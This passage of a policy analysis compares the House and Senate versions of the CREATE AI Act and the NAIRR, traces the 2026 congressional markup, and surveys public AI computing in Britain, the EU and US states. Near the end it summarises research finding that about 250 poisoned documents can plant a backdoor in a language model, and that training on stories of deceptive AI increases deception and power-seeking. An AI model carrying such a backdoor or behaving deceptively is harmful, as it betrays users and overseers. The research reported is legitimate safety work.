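No university or law firm appears to have published an opinion on the House rule. Some universities have explained how they interpret "foreign country of concern" for other purposes. The University of Tennessee's *Foreign Country of Concern* glossary entry repeats the statute's four countries and the Secretary of State's power to add more. The research security office at the University of Arizona counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China and excludes Taiwan. If NSF did the same, a business school that taught courses at its own centre in Hong Kong would face the same problem as a university with a campus in Shanghai. Arizona's list also includes Cuba and Venezuela, which it takes from other federal rules. They would count under the House text only if the Secretary of State added them.

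Under the Senate bill, eligibility depends on the person's ties instead of the institution's. The bill excludes anyone who works for, or is authorized to act for, one of the listed governments. The list comes from a law on defence purchases and covers the same four countries. A university with a Shanghai campus would remain eligible. The biologist in North Carolina could apply, but her colleagues in Shanghai could not because they are not based in the United States.

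The Senate rule would also be hard to apply in some cases. If a visiting scholar in California is on paid leave from a state university in Beijing, NSF would have to decide whether that job counts as employment by the Chinese government. A student on a Chinese government scholarship might not count as its employee. The House substitute has no rule that excludes either of them personally, provided that their American university qualifies.

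The Senate rule would also be harder for NSF to enforce, because the director would have to make sure that every user met it, including thousands of students. Checking whether institutions have campuses abroad would take much less work, but it would not identify anyone who secretly worked for a foreign government.

Both texts add more general rules on research security. The House substitute relies on existing statutes, which among other things restrict participation in certain foreign recruitment programmes and require applicants for federal research money to disclose their other funding. The Senate bill relies on a presidential memorandum from January 2021, or any policy that replaces it, and requires the Program Management Office to name someone responsible for compliance. A president could therefore tighten or loosen the Senate bill's rules by issuing a new policy, but would need Congress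 to change the statutes the House substitute cites.

The House substitute's citizenship and residency rule for staff, which the Senate bill does not include, would also stop the Operating Entity from hiring engineers on temporary work visas. University computing centres recruit internationally, so the rule could make specialist jobs harder to fill.

### Open source and fees

The Senate bill encourages open source for software that researchers develop with the NAIRR's resources. A small firm that used free computing time to write a commercial product could expect NSF to encourage it to publish the code. The House substitute does not cover such software but, as the House Science Committee amended it, encourages open source for contributed resources, which the Senate bill does not mention.

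The Senate rule may not cover trained AI models. Elsewhere the bill lists "software" and "models" as separate kinds of resource, so a team could argue that its code was software but its trained model was not. This distinction matters for research on harmful systems. For example, the Louisiana team that studied attacks on coding assistants could publish its testing code without releasing a model that inserts malicious instructions. Neither text requires publication, so NSF could advise against it where the risks were high.

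The fee provisions differ mainly in who could be charged. The House substitute describes cost-based charges for resources beyond a free or subsidised tier, while the Senate bill allows such charges for "specified eligible users". Suppose a small firm wanted 10,000 GPU-hours, the free tier gave each applicant 2,000, and NSF charged $3 an hour. Under the House text, the firm would pay $24,000 for the 8,000 hours above the free tier. Under the Senate bill, NSF could give universities the free hours and charge the firm $30,000 for all 10,000. Both texts allow prices to differ between types of user, so the House version might permit something similar, but the Senate wording makes it easier.

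The Senate bill gives NSF clearer control over the fees it collects. Federal agencies normally have to pass their receipts to the Treasury. The bill exempts these fees and lets the Program Management Office spend them in any later year without a further appropriation. The House substitute lets NSF keep fees and use them for the NAIRR but does not set out these details. NSF's lawyers might interpret the House text as allowing the same thing, but they would have less statutory language to support that reading.

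The Senate bill also ties the size of the free tier to "available funds", which could include fees from earlier years, while the House substitute ties it to "appropriated funds". If the NAIRR collected $3 million from small firms, the Senate wording would more clearly let NSF use that money to give university researchers extra free hours. Little would probably be left over, since cost-based fees are meant to cover the expense of serving the firms that pay them.

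### What the two chambers would have to settle

The House text requires NSF to establish the NAIRR only if the pilot succeeds, while the Senate bill requires it regardless, so negotiators could not keep both provisions. They could compromise by giving the director a year to publish a decision on the pilot and requiring NSF to establish the NAIRR unless the decision was negative. Alternatively, the House could accept the Senate's requirement. Supporters of the House text would now give up little by doing so, because NSF has already committed $35 million to an operations centre and is unlikely to declare the pilot a failure.

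They would also have to choose between a permanent office in NSF and the freer arrangement in the House text. The Senate's office would give Congress a specific person to question when the programme went wrong. Either structure could include the Senate's annual report and advisory committee.

If negotiators combined the House and Senate rules on foreign ties, NSF would have to check both institutions and individuals, and universities with Chinese campuses would still not know whether they qualified. A clearer rule would bar anyone from using the NAIRR inside a listed country and keep the Senate's exclusion of people who work for the listed governments.

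Other differences could disappear if one chamber accepted the other's additions. The House text requires the national AI research institutes, a network of research centres that NSF and other agencies fund, to coordinate and share resources with the NAIRR. The Senate bill lacks this requirement but doesn't conflict with it or with the supporting roles the House text gives other agencies. The House's safety review would also fit into the Senate bill if someone wrote the missing rules. The Senate could ask for full access for congressional staff.

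Neither text reserves a share of computing for safety research or authorises a sum of money. If each chamber passed its current text and they appointed a conference committee, its members would generally have to stay within the differences between the two versions, so it would be harder to restore the reserved share or include an authorised sum at that stage. Supporters would do better to propose these provisions before the chambers vote, while members can still amend the bills freely.

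## The committee vote of June 2026 and what followed

The House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act 29-0 on 25 June 2026, but the bill has gone no further. The Senate committee in charge of the companion bill had not voted on it by late October. The House and Senate will have to reconcile their two texts only if both chambers pass a bill, and neither has come close to doing so.

### Ten bills in one meeting

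The committee approved ten AI bills that day, none with more than one vote against, according to the House Science Committee's record of the markup:

| Bill | Subject | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act | The NAIRR | 29-0 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The federal centre that tests AI models | 29-0 |
| AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | Preparing federal data for AI training | 29-0 |
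| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Voluntary reporting of faults in AI systems | 29-0 |
| NSF AI Education Act | Scholarships and training | 33-0 |
| READ AI Models Act | Templates for documenting AI models | 35-0 |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Detecting and labelling AI-made content | 35-0 |
| Workforce for AI Trust Act | Fellowships and training in trustworthy AI | 35-0 |
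| LIFT AI Act | Teaching schoolchildren about AI | 34-1 |
| Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act | Measuring data centres' use of energy and water | 34-1 |

Since 35 members voted on some of the bills that day, at least six did not vote on the CREATE AI Act. This probably does not mean that they quietly opposed it, because three other bills had the same 29-0 result and members often miss some votes in a long meeting.

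Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, said in a committee statement that the ten bills would expand access to research and strengthen national security. He said he looked forward to "advancing them through the legislative process" but gave no date for a floor vote. Obernolte told the committee that advanced AI research should continue at universities across the country as well as at large companies, Roll Call reported.

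In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, Lofgren (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, credited the bill to its original sponsor, Anna Eshoo, and called it "ready for the finish line last congress". She looked forward to moving from the pilot to "full programmatic implementation", but the House substitute, which the committee adopted at the same meeting, would let NSF's director decide whether to make that move.

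Members kept the meeting harmonious partly by setting disputes aside. They withdrew nine amendments to other bills, according to the record kept by House Science Committee Democrats. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted the government to study how data centres affect nearby communities. She said the majority had threatened to pull the data-centre bill if she offered her amendment, Roll Call reported. Babin replied that he encouraged debate but that nobody should assume the committee would automatically consider an idea. The committee voted down two Democratic amendments to the NSF education bill.

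No member withdrew an amendment to the CREATE AI Act or lost a vote on one. Obernolte's rewrite had already removed the share of computing reserved for safety research, and the bill authorised no sum of money for members to argue over. Members who wanted to discuss the risks of AI did so during debate on the bill for the federal testing centre. They tasked the centre with assessing trends in autonomous AI research and development, and provided for standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

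### Sponsors, endorsers and opponents

The House bill had 35 sponsors in early September 2026, 26 Democrats and 9 Republicans, according to LegiScan. The 2023 House bill had 69. The number of Republicans fell from 12 to 9, but their share rose from 17 to 26 percent. Sponsorship is an imperfect measure of support. Babin and Lofgren both spoke well of the bill in June, but neither is a sponsor.

Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, signed on to the Senate bill on 23 July, giving it four sponsors from each party. Only eight of the 100 senators sponsor the bill, but they include Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats.

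The House Science Committee's page for the House bill lists SeedAI, IEEE-USA and the Information Technology Industry Council as endorsers. IEEE-USA represents engineers, some of whom might use the NAIRR. The Council represents technology companies, including some that sell the chips and cloud services a larger NAIRR would need. The support of these last two groups shows that likely users and suppliers both like the idea, but neither would bear much of the cost.

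No member of Congress or organisation is publicly known to oppose the 2026 bill. It would not regulate companies or authorise spending, so few people have a reason to fight it. Those most likely to lose out are researchers in other fields whose NSF grants might shrink to pay for the NAIRR, but they cannot yet tell which of them would lose money.

### What a unanimous vote predicts

The vote is good evidence that the bill could pass the House if leaders brought it to a vote. Under the faster procedure for bills with little opposition, it would need 290 votes if all 435 members voted. Democrats won 215 seats in 2024, so about 75 Republicans would have to support it even if every Democrat voted in favour. That looks achievable, because no Republican on the committee opposed the bill.

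The committee vote is much weaker evidence that leaders will bring the bill to the floor. In 2024 the House committee approved the earlier bill by voice vote and the Senate committee approved its companion, yet neither chamber held a floor vote. That bill was further along than the current one is now, because it had cleared a committee in each chamber.

Lack of opposition may even make a bill easier to postpone. The pilot is running and NSF has hired an operator for the next stage, so another month's delay does not shut down a computer or cancel a project. House leaders can therefore delay the bill with little complaint.

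### The Great American AI Act

Three weeks before the markup, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a draft of more than 260 pages that offered another way to write the NAIRR into law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 4 June that the draft would also codify existing federal programmes.

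Most of the attention went to the draft's rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. The rules would apply to companies that had trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had revenue above $50 million in the previous year. These companies would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. Licensed outside organisations would audit the developers.

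Users of the NAIRR would be very unlikely to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. If an H100 chip performs 10^15 operations a second and a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, the run would take about 69 million chip-hours to reach it. The pilot's government-supported machines, equivalent to about 1,784 H100s, would need more than four years, even with no other users. The frontier rules and the NAIRR section would therefore apply to almost entirely different people.

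In exchange for the new federal rules, the draft would preempt, or override, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Development covers what a company does before it releases a model, including training and safety testing. A state law that required AI companies to test new models before release would probably be preempted. The draft exempts laws that apply to everyone, such as a general law against fraud.

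#### A stronger NAIRR than in the separate bill

The NAIRR section takes up 25 pages of the draft. It resembles the bill that Obernolte and Beyer had introduced in March 2025 much more closely than the House substitute that the committee approved later in June:

| | Great American AI Act draft | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to establish the NAIRR | Within one year | If the director finds the pilot successful; no deadline |
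| Supervision | Steering subcommittee, NSF programme office and advisory committees | NSF's director |
| Operating Entity | Required | Optional |
| Checks on performance | Yearly public evaluation and periodic independent assessment | Operating Entity's own yearly report, if NSF appoints one |
| Computing for safety research | "Significant percentage" reserved for safety, security and public-interest projects, which also get priority when computing is scarce | No reserved share or priority |
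| Review of proposed research for safety | Required | Not required |
| Small companies | Under seven years old with fewer than 500 employees, or officially designated as start-ups | Only those that have received federal money |
| Authorised sum | None | None |

The draft shortens the list of subjects that would qualify for the reserved share. The 2025 bill named several, including privacy and security, while the draft names only the safety and security of AI systems. But the draft keeps the open-ended public-interest category, which was the main weakness of the earlier rule.

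The draft and the House substitute differ on which small companies could apply. A three-year-old company with 40 employees and no federal money would qualify under the draft but not under the substitute. A ten-year-old company of the same size with an old federal grant would qualify under the substitute, but under the draft it would need to be officially designated as a start-up or emerging technology company, or belong to a new category approved by NSF and the White House science office.

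Publishers might have objected to a clause in the draft that would require the NAIRR's shared data collection to ensure access to federally funded content, including research journals, journalism, music and film. The NAIRR section does not mention copyright, and many such works are only partly federally funded. A publisher could reasonably ask whether a small grant to a film would let researchers train AI models on the whole film.

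In June, Obernolte put his name to a version of the NAIRR with a binding share of computing for safety research, and three weeks later to another with no such share. This makes it less likely that he dropped the share from the House substitute because he objected to it in principle. Two possible but unconfirmed explanations are that he accepted it in the draft to win Trahan's support, or that he reused the 2025 wording while the two of them negotiated over preemption.

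### Whether to join the two

Supporters of the NAIRR had two good reasons to want it in the larger bill. The draft's version would bind NSF more tightly, and a bill on frontier models might get floor time that a research programme could not get alone. Republicans who wanted preemption and Democrats who wanted safety rules would both have had reason to press for a vote, and the NAIRR could have passed as part of the bill.

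Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces the growing pressure for frontier AI legislation to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a related model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argues that the government should not have to improvise like this and needs to start building expertise before a more serious emergency. He calls the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework.

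Even so, Bullock opposes the draft as written because of its preemption provision. Some commentators thought the provision would override only the three existing state laws on frontier safety, in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock doubts that a court would read it so narrowly, because no existing preemption law uses its phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no precedent to follow. He thinks most AI safety advocates and some child-safety groups would drop their opposition if the sponsors could show that the narrow reading was right.

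Congress had already refused twice to preempt state AI laws. The Senate kept such a measure out of a tax and spending package in July 2025. That December, negotiators left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill even though President Trump and leading Republicans supported it, MeriTalk reported. Combining the NAIRR bill with a third attempt would have made its passage depend on one of the most disputed questions in AI policy, although nobody opposed the bill itself.

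A larger bill also has to satisfy more committees, each of which could delay it or ask for changes. The separate NAIRR bill went only to the House Science Committee. In April 2026, the House referred H.R. 8516, which LegiScan lists as a related bill, to seven committees because its provisions fell within all their areas. The Great American AI Act draft would probably also go to several committees, since it covers whistleblowers, financial crime, job-market data and cybersecurity.

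The NAIRR would also have brought the package few votes. Bullock mentions it once, as mostly irrelevant to catastrophic risk. A member who objects to preemption is unlikely to accept it in exchange for university computing, and negotiators who needed a shorter bill could have cut the NAIRR section without losing much support. The separate bill was the safer choice for people who mainly wanted the NAIRR, although it would have been better with the draft's stronger wording.

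The House committee had in effect started to split the package into separate bills in June. Besides the NAIRR bill, it approved bills on several other subjects in the draft, including the federal testing centre, documentation for AI models and AI teaching in schools. It left out the frontier rules and preemption.

On 23 July the frontier rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan initially led together. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill came from the Great American AI Act and would require audits and transparency reports.

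Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the two were still talking but that he was not formally on the new version. It counted three serious frontier bills, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. One is a draft from a group that includes Beyer, the lead Democrat on the House CREATE AI Act. Without preemption, these bills no longer contain the exchange that the June package depended on, and no one is known to have introduced the full Great American AI Act.

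### From the summer recess to the elections

Neither chamber held a floor vote on the CREATE AI Act after the June markup. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session 24* (2026), the agenda for a markup on 5 August, lists five bills, including measures on chatbots, AI toys and children's privacy, but not S. 4441, the Senate version of the act. On 23 October the Senate bill's status was still "Introduced", with no recorded votes.

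In September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). The House left anyway, and the Senate stayed only a little longer. In late September, News From The States judged that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the elections, a fairly weak one on electricity costs (*‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026).

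The CREATE AI Act was one of many AI bills that stalled in the autumn, so its delay needs no special explanation. But House Democrats were demanding safeguards against the dangers of AI, and a bill to share computing among researchers would have done little to meet that demand. Leaders also had more obvious ways to show voters they were acting on AI.

### The defence and spending bills

With about four weeks left before this Congress ends, the most realistic way to pass the CREATE AI Act is to add it to a bill that Congress already has to pass. As a separate bill, it would have to pass both chambers in identical form over the Christmas period. The Senate could skip its committee's vote if no senator objected, but both chambers would still have to pass the bill.

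The annual defence bill is one possible vehicle for the CREATE AI Act. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compared in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Wicker, who signed on to the CREATE AI Act in July, sponsors the Senate version, according to PolicyRisk's legislative database entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The NAIRR therefore has a supporter close to the negotiations, though he is not known to have proposed adding it to the defence bill.

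This route has good precedents. Congress ordered the original NAIRR study in the defence bill for 2021, and both current texts would amend the AI law that was part of that bill. The 2025 defence bill also included major AI provisions, even after negotiators had removed preemption. A short bill with sponsors from both parties would fit that pattern better than the Great American AI Act would have.

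The CREATE AI Act could also pass as part of a spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting its 2027 defence spending bill on 15 November, six weeks after the budget year began. Congress often combines unfinished spending bills into one large law at the end of the year, and leaders sometimes attach unrelated measures. Such a law could also give NSF money for the NAIRR without including the act. That might help researchers waiting for computing time in 2027 more than passing the act without funding.

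As of early December, there is no public record of an attempt to add the CREATE AI Act to a defence or spending bill. Negotiators usually settle these additions in private and publish the result shortly before the vote, so the Act could still be added.

### A Democratic Congress in January

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. Hashim and colleagues expect them to hold many more hearings on AI then. In some ways this should help a new CREATE AI Act. Democrats make up about three-quarters of the House bill's sponsors, and Schumer could decide what reaches the Senate floor if his party keeps him as its leader. Lofgren, whose 2024 text authorised $430 million a year for the NAIRR, would be a natural choice to chair the House Science Committee.

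The new majority could therefore start from a more generous text and restore some of the safety rules. The bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. His AI Action Plan supported the NAIRR, but he might find a bill that authorised billions of dollars harder to accept than one that authorised no money.

The bill would also have to compete with the frontier bills for many of the same people's attention. Beyer and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, both sponsor the CREATE AI Act and are behind one of the new proposals for frontier models. They may reasonably decide that rules for dangerous models are more urgent than a law for a computing programme that already exists.

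## Public computing for AI research in Britain, the European Union and US states

While the CREATE AI Act waits in Congress, other governments are already paying for shared AI computing. In their Fortune article, Björkman and Brewer give three examples: up to £2 billion for Britain's AI Research Resource, up to €200 billion under the European Union's InvestAI initiative, and China's national computing network. The British figure is nearly twice what the government has promised for the AI Research Resource. Three-quarters of the European figure is private money that investors have earmarked for AI of every kind.

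### What the foreign figures cover

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits up to £2 billion of public money by 2030 to public computing as a whole. Just over £1 billion is for the AI Research Resource. Up to £750 million is for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which will run both AI and the simulations that physicists and climate scientists depend on. It is easy to mistake the total for the AI Research Resource's share, because British ministers have confused the two themselves. In the foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress update, the prime minister linked the whole £2 billion to a twentyfold expansion that the roadmap promises only for the AI Research Resource.

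The European sum combines €150 billion that companies and investors had already pledged with €50 billion that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, added when she announced it in February 2025, according to VOA's *EU's AI push to get $50 billion boost* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the investors had earmarked their share for "AI-related opportunities" over five years, which could include stakes in chatbot start-ups as well as data centres. Of the other €50 billion, €20 billion was for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) says the EU's first contributions would come from existing programmes, so part of the money was not new.

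The table separates what governments have promised from what they hope companies will add:

| | Public money | Private money expected | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Research Resource | Over £1 billion | No figure | Researchers and small firms |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Up to £750 million | No figure | Scientists, with some industrial access |
| EU AI Factories | €10 billion | More than ten times the public sum | Start-ups, industry and scientists |
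| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | At least €20 billion | Industry, public bodies and researchers |

China's National Integrated Computing Network is harder to compare because it is mainly an industrial policy for data centres. In 2022 the government approved eight regional hubs under its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan, which moves computing work from the crowded east coast to inland provinces with cheaper land and electricity. By mid-2024, Chinese officials put direct investment in the hubs at more than 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) and total investment at more than 200 billion yuan. Businesses and government offices use the centres for ordinary computing as well as AI. Björkman and Brewer are right that the state directs the network, but the term "AI research stack" makes it sound much more like the NAIRR than it is.

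### Britain's AI Research Resource

The British programme is the closest foreign equivalent of the NAIRR. It began with two government-funded supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and the smaller Dawn at Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. It has about three times the capacity of all the NAIRR pilot's federally supported GPUs combined, counted the same way as in the earlier table of the pilot's chips.

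The government has since expanded the Cambridge site. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reported that the £36 million investment would increase the centre's computing power sixfold and give British researchers their first access to AMD's newest chips through the programme. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists the resulting machine, Zenith, alongside Isambard-AI. The government has also earmarked up to £250 million for cloud capacity. Meese (2026) reported in *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia* that in October 2026 NVIDIA donated computing for AI research in Britain.

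By 2030 the programme is supposed to grow from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS", a measure of how many billion billion calculations its machines can do per second. The first phase cost about £250 million. Adding nineteen times as much capacity for a little over £1 billion would cost about a fifth as much per exaFLOPS. This could be possible because chips improve quickly and newer ones get much of their rated speed by working with less precise numbers. Because of that lower precision, twenty times the exaFLOPS may not let researchers do twenty times the work.

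#### Who gets time on the machines

Access is free, but applicants receive no cash. Newcomers can ask for up to 10,000 GPU-hours through the Gateway route, and small and medium-sized organisations developing a product can get up to 20,000 through Rapid Access. Larger projects have to wait for a competition. The latest, described in the UK government's *AI open access call*, offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, enough to run the whole machine for 61 days. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours.

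These limits would exclude the hospital study described earlier, which needs 15,360 GPU-hours, too many for Gateway and too few for the open call. The university team is studying a surgical complication and has no product to develop, so it would have to shrink the study or find a use for three times as much computing. The NAIRR pilot routinely handles requests of this size, though its machines are much smaller.

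The open call also chooses winners in an unusual way. Every applicant must review up to five rival proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline is disqualified. Officials sort the proposals into three tiers and can then draw lots among those that reviewers rated highly. A lottery spares reviewers from inventing differences between equally good proposals. It would also allow a fairer version of the comparison suggested earlier for the NAIRR pilot, because only chance would have determined which proposals in the draw won.

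Businesses, but not universities, have to pay part of the cost of their projects. For a small firm doing industrial research, the computing time it receives can make up at most 70 percent of the project's cost, so a firm that received time worth £70,000 would have to spend at least £30,000 on staff and other expenses. The limit falls to 45 percent for work closer to the market.

The government's roadmap guarantees access for its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and its Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Officials may also pause any researcher's work to free computing for urgent national needs. The open call's priority areas include fusion energy and medical research but not AI safety, so an independent safety researcher would have to apply under the broad heading of AI for scientific discovery.

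#### Results so far

Isambard-AI, which cost £225 million, supported about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Some awards are far larger than any known award from the NAIRR pilot. Prima Mente, a company that develops blood tests for dementia, received a million GPU-hours through the government's Sovereign AI Fund and trained a model with 100 billion parameters. A Manchester team used only 384 GPU-hours (eight GPUs for two days) to adapt a weather model to map air pollution.

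Two of the ten projects in the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* concern AI safety, and both needed enough computing to train language models from scratch. In one, the AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to measure how much malicious text an attacker must add to a model's training data to plant a "backdoor", a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The team found that about 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes, although researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more.

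The other, by Geodesic Research, tested whether a model behaves worse if it is trained on stories about deceptive AI. The researchers wrote artificial news, papers and fiction showing AI in a good or bad light and added them to the training data. Models trained on the bad examples became more prone to deception and power-seeking, while the good examples had the opposite effect, even at 0.1 percent of the data. The experiment required control over all the training data, which a university or small nonprofit would not have if it could only query a finished commercial model. The host university chose these projects as success stories, but they show that public machines can support safety experiments that depend on training, if researchers are given computing time.

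The official evaluation is also favourable. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the consultancy London Economics counted 414 projects at 43 universities and called the speed of construction "remarkable". About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. The evidence comes largely from people who had received free computing and had good reason to want more. A companion report forecasts a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI computing, since most of the machines' economic effects are still to come.

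Bristol says every call for time on Isambard-AI has attracted more requests than the machine could meet. The evaluation found that capacity was sufficient during the period it studied and began to look tight only later. Both can be true, because the evaluation covers the start-up phase, before the government began giving large allocations to companies.

Estimates of national demand are less reliable. Salmon reports that another consultancy, Technopolis, estimated that Britain currently uses 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year and that national programmes supply about 15 percent of them. That share would be at least 5 billion hours, more than a hundred times what Isambard-AI could deliver in a year of continuous running. The 15 percent probably reflects where the people Technopolis surveyed got their computing, rather than a share of all computing in the country, and many of those people already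 used national machines.

### The EU's AI Factories and gigafactories

The EU has 19 AI Factories in 16 member states. An AI Factory is a supercomputer suited to AI, with staff who help people use it. The European Commission expected most of the factories to be operating by the end of 2026. They are overseen by the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers. Thirteen "antennas" extend the factories' services to other places.

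Access is free, and companies and scientists apply through separate tracks. A small firm can try out a machine within two working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* page. It can then move up to the "Fast Lane", which provides up to 50,000 GPU-hours according to EXCELLERAT, a European supercomputing project, or apply for a large-scale allocation, which has two deadlines a month. Scientists had six deadlines in 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). A university team that just missed one could wait two months to apply, while a start-up seeking a large-scale allocation would wait two weeks at most.

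The two tracks reflect the EU's hope of creating European AI companies, with research as one of several means to that end. The NAIRR, by contrast, would serve universities first and admit small firms only if they had received federal money. The European rules are otherwise light. EuroHPC JU asks users to acknowledge the programme in their publications, help publicise it and submit a final report.

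The gigafactories will be even more industrial. In 2025 the Commission planned four, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) now provides for up to seven. Groups of companies and other partners will build and run them, and the EU and national governments will buy computing time. A guaranteed first customer makes it easier for a gigafactory to borrow or attract investors, and the governments get computing without running the machines.

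ERA Portal Austria (2026) puts the public contribution at up to €10 billion. Most of it will come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and still needs member states' agreement. The call for bids closed on 12 November 2026, the winners will be known in early 2027, and they will then have 18 months to start operating. Researchers are unlikely to use a gigafactory before 2028. The Commission presents the project as a path to technological independence, but according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, it has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, to secure the chips.

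### New York and California

Two American states have taken up the same idea, but only New York has built anything. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed Empire AI in January 2024 as a computing centre for the state's universities to share. It began with more than $400 million, with up to $275 million from the state and the rest from the universities and private donors, including the Simons Foundation. New York added $90 million in 2025, and more institutions joined.

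Empire AI's machines are at the University at Buffalo. The first, Alpha, started running in 2024 with 96 H100 chips, and its planned successor, Beta, has 288 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. Only researchers at member institutions, such as Columbia, Cornell and the state and city university systems, can use Empire AI. A professor at a small private college in New York that has not joined could not use it, but she could apply to the NAIRR pilot on the same terms as a professor at Columbia. One advantage of restricting access is that members that have put in their own money have a reason to keep the machines running well.

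California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is better known for its safety rules for companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but it also provides for a consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably at the University of California. When Newsom signed the law, the state had no such cluster and no money for one. The consortium's 14 members would include academics, labour representatives and AI experts, and their report is due by 1 January 2027. They would plan for a platform that the public fully owns, and for staff to run it and train users.

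The CalCompute section takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it, which anyone can check in the budget. The condition in the House substitute is harder to check because it depends on the NSF director's judgment of whether the pilot succeeded.

### The Genesis Mission

The federal government has a second programme that combines AI, science and large computers. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The order directed the department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform, and to use it on chosen problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department was given 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of those problems.

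The Genesis Mission and the NAIRR have mostly different users. Under the order, the department picks the problems and the work centres on its own laboratories and approved partners, while researchers using the NAIRR propose their own problems. A university chemist who collaborates with a national laboratory might use both, but a lecturer who wants GPUs for a class of 150, or a nonprofit that wants to test chatbots for deception, would get little from the Genesis Mission.

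The two programmes compete indirectly for money, because different subcommittees in Congress write the budgets of NSF and the Department of Energy. They compete more directly inside the department, because the House substitute requires it to support the NAIRR "as practicable and appropriate". An official who must serve both programmes with one supercomputer will probably put the president's first. The two may also compete for gifts. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, all four of which have contributed to the NAIRR pilot.

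The Genesis Mission may harm the NAIRR most by replacing it in the White House's plans. The AI Action Plan endorsed the NAIRR in July 2025, four months before the order creating the Genesis Mission. An administration that wants credit for AI in science can now cite its own programme, so it has less reason to press Congress for one that began under President Biden.

### Owned, bought and donated computing

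The programmes differ in where their computing comes from, how long their money lasts and whom they admit:

| Programme | Source of computing | Money | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Research Resource | Mostly owned, some bought and donated | Government plan to 2030 | UK researchers, firms and public bodies |
| EU AI Factories | Owned | Multi-year EU budgets and national funds | Europe-wide, with separate tracks for industry and science |
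| EU gigafactories | Bought from industry | Mostly from the budget that starts in 2028 | Not yet open |
| Empire AI | Owned | State grants, universities and donors | Member institutions only |
| CalCompute | Owned, if built | None until the legislature provides it | Undecided |
| Genesis Mission | Owned, with company partners | Annual | National laboratories and approved partners |
| NAIRR pilot | Owned by agencies and universities, plus donations | Annual, plus one-time gifts | US researchers and teachers |
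| NAIRR under the bill | Undecided | Annual | Eligible US institutions |

British figures allow a rough comparison of the costs of owning and renting. The government expects to have invested about £350 million in Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. Isambard-AI alone could supply about 239 million GPU-hours in five years of continuous running. Dividing the full £350 million by those hours gives £1.47 an hour, or about $2 at an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound, compared with the $3 assumed earlier for a rented chip. Owning is cheaper if researchers keep the machine busy more than about two-thirds of the time. The calculation leaves out Dawn's output, which makes owning look more expensive than it is, and any electricity or staff costs outside the £350 million, which makes owning look cheaper.

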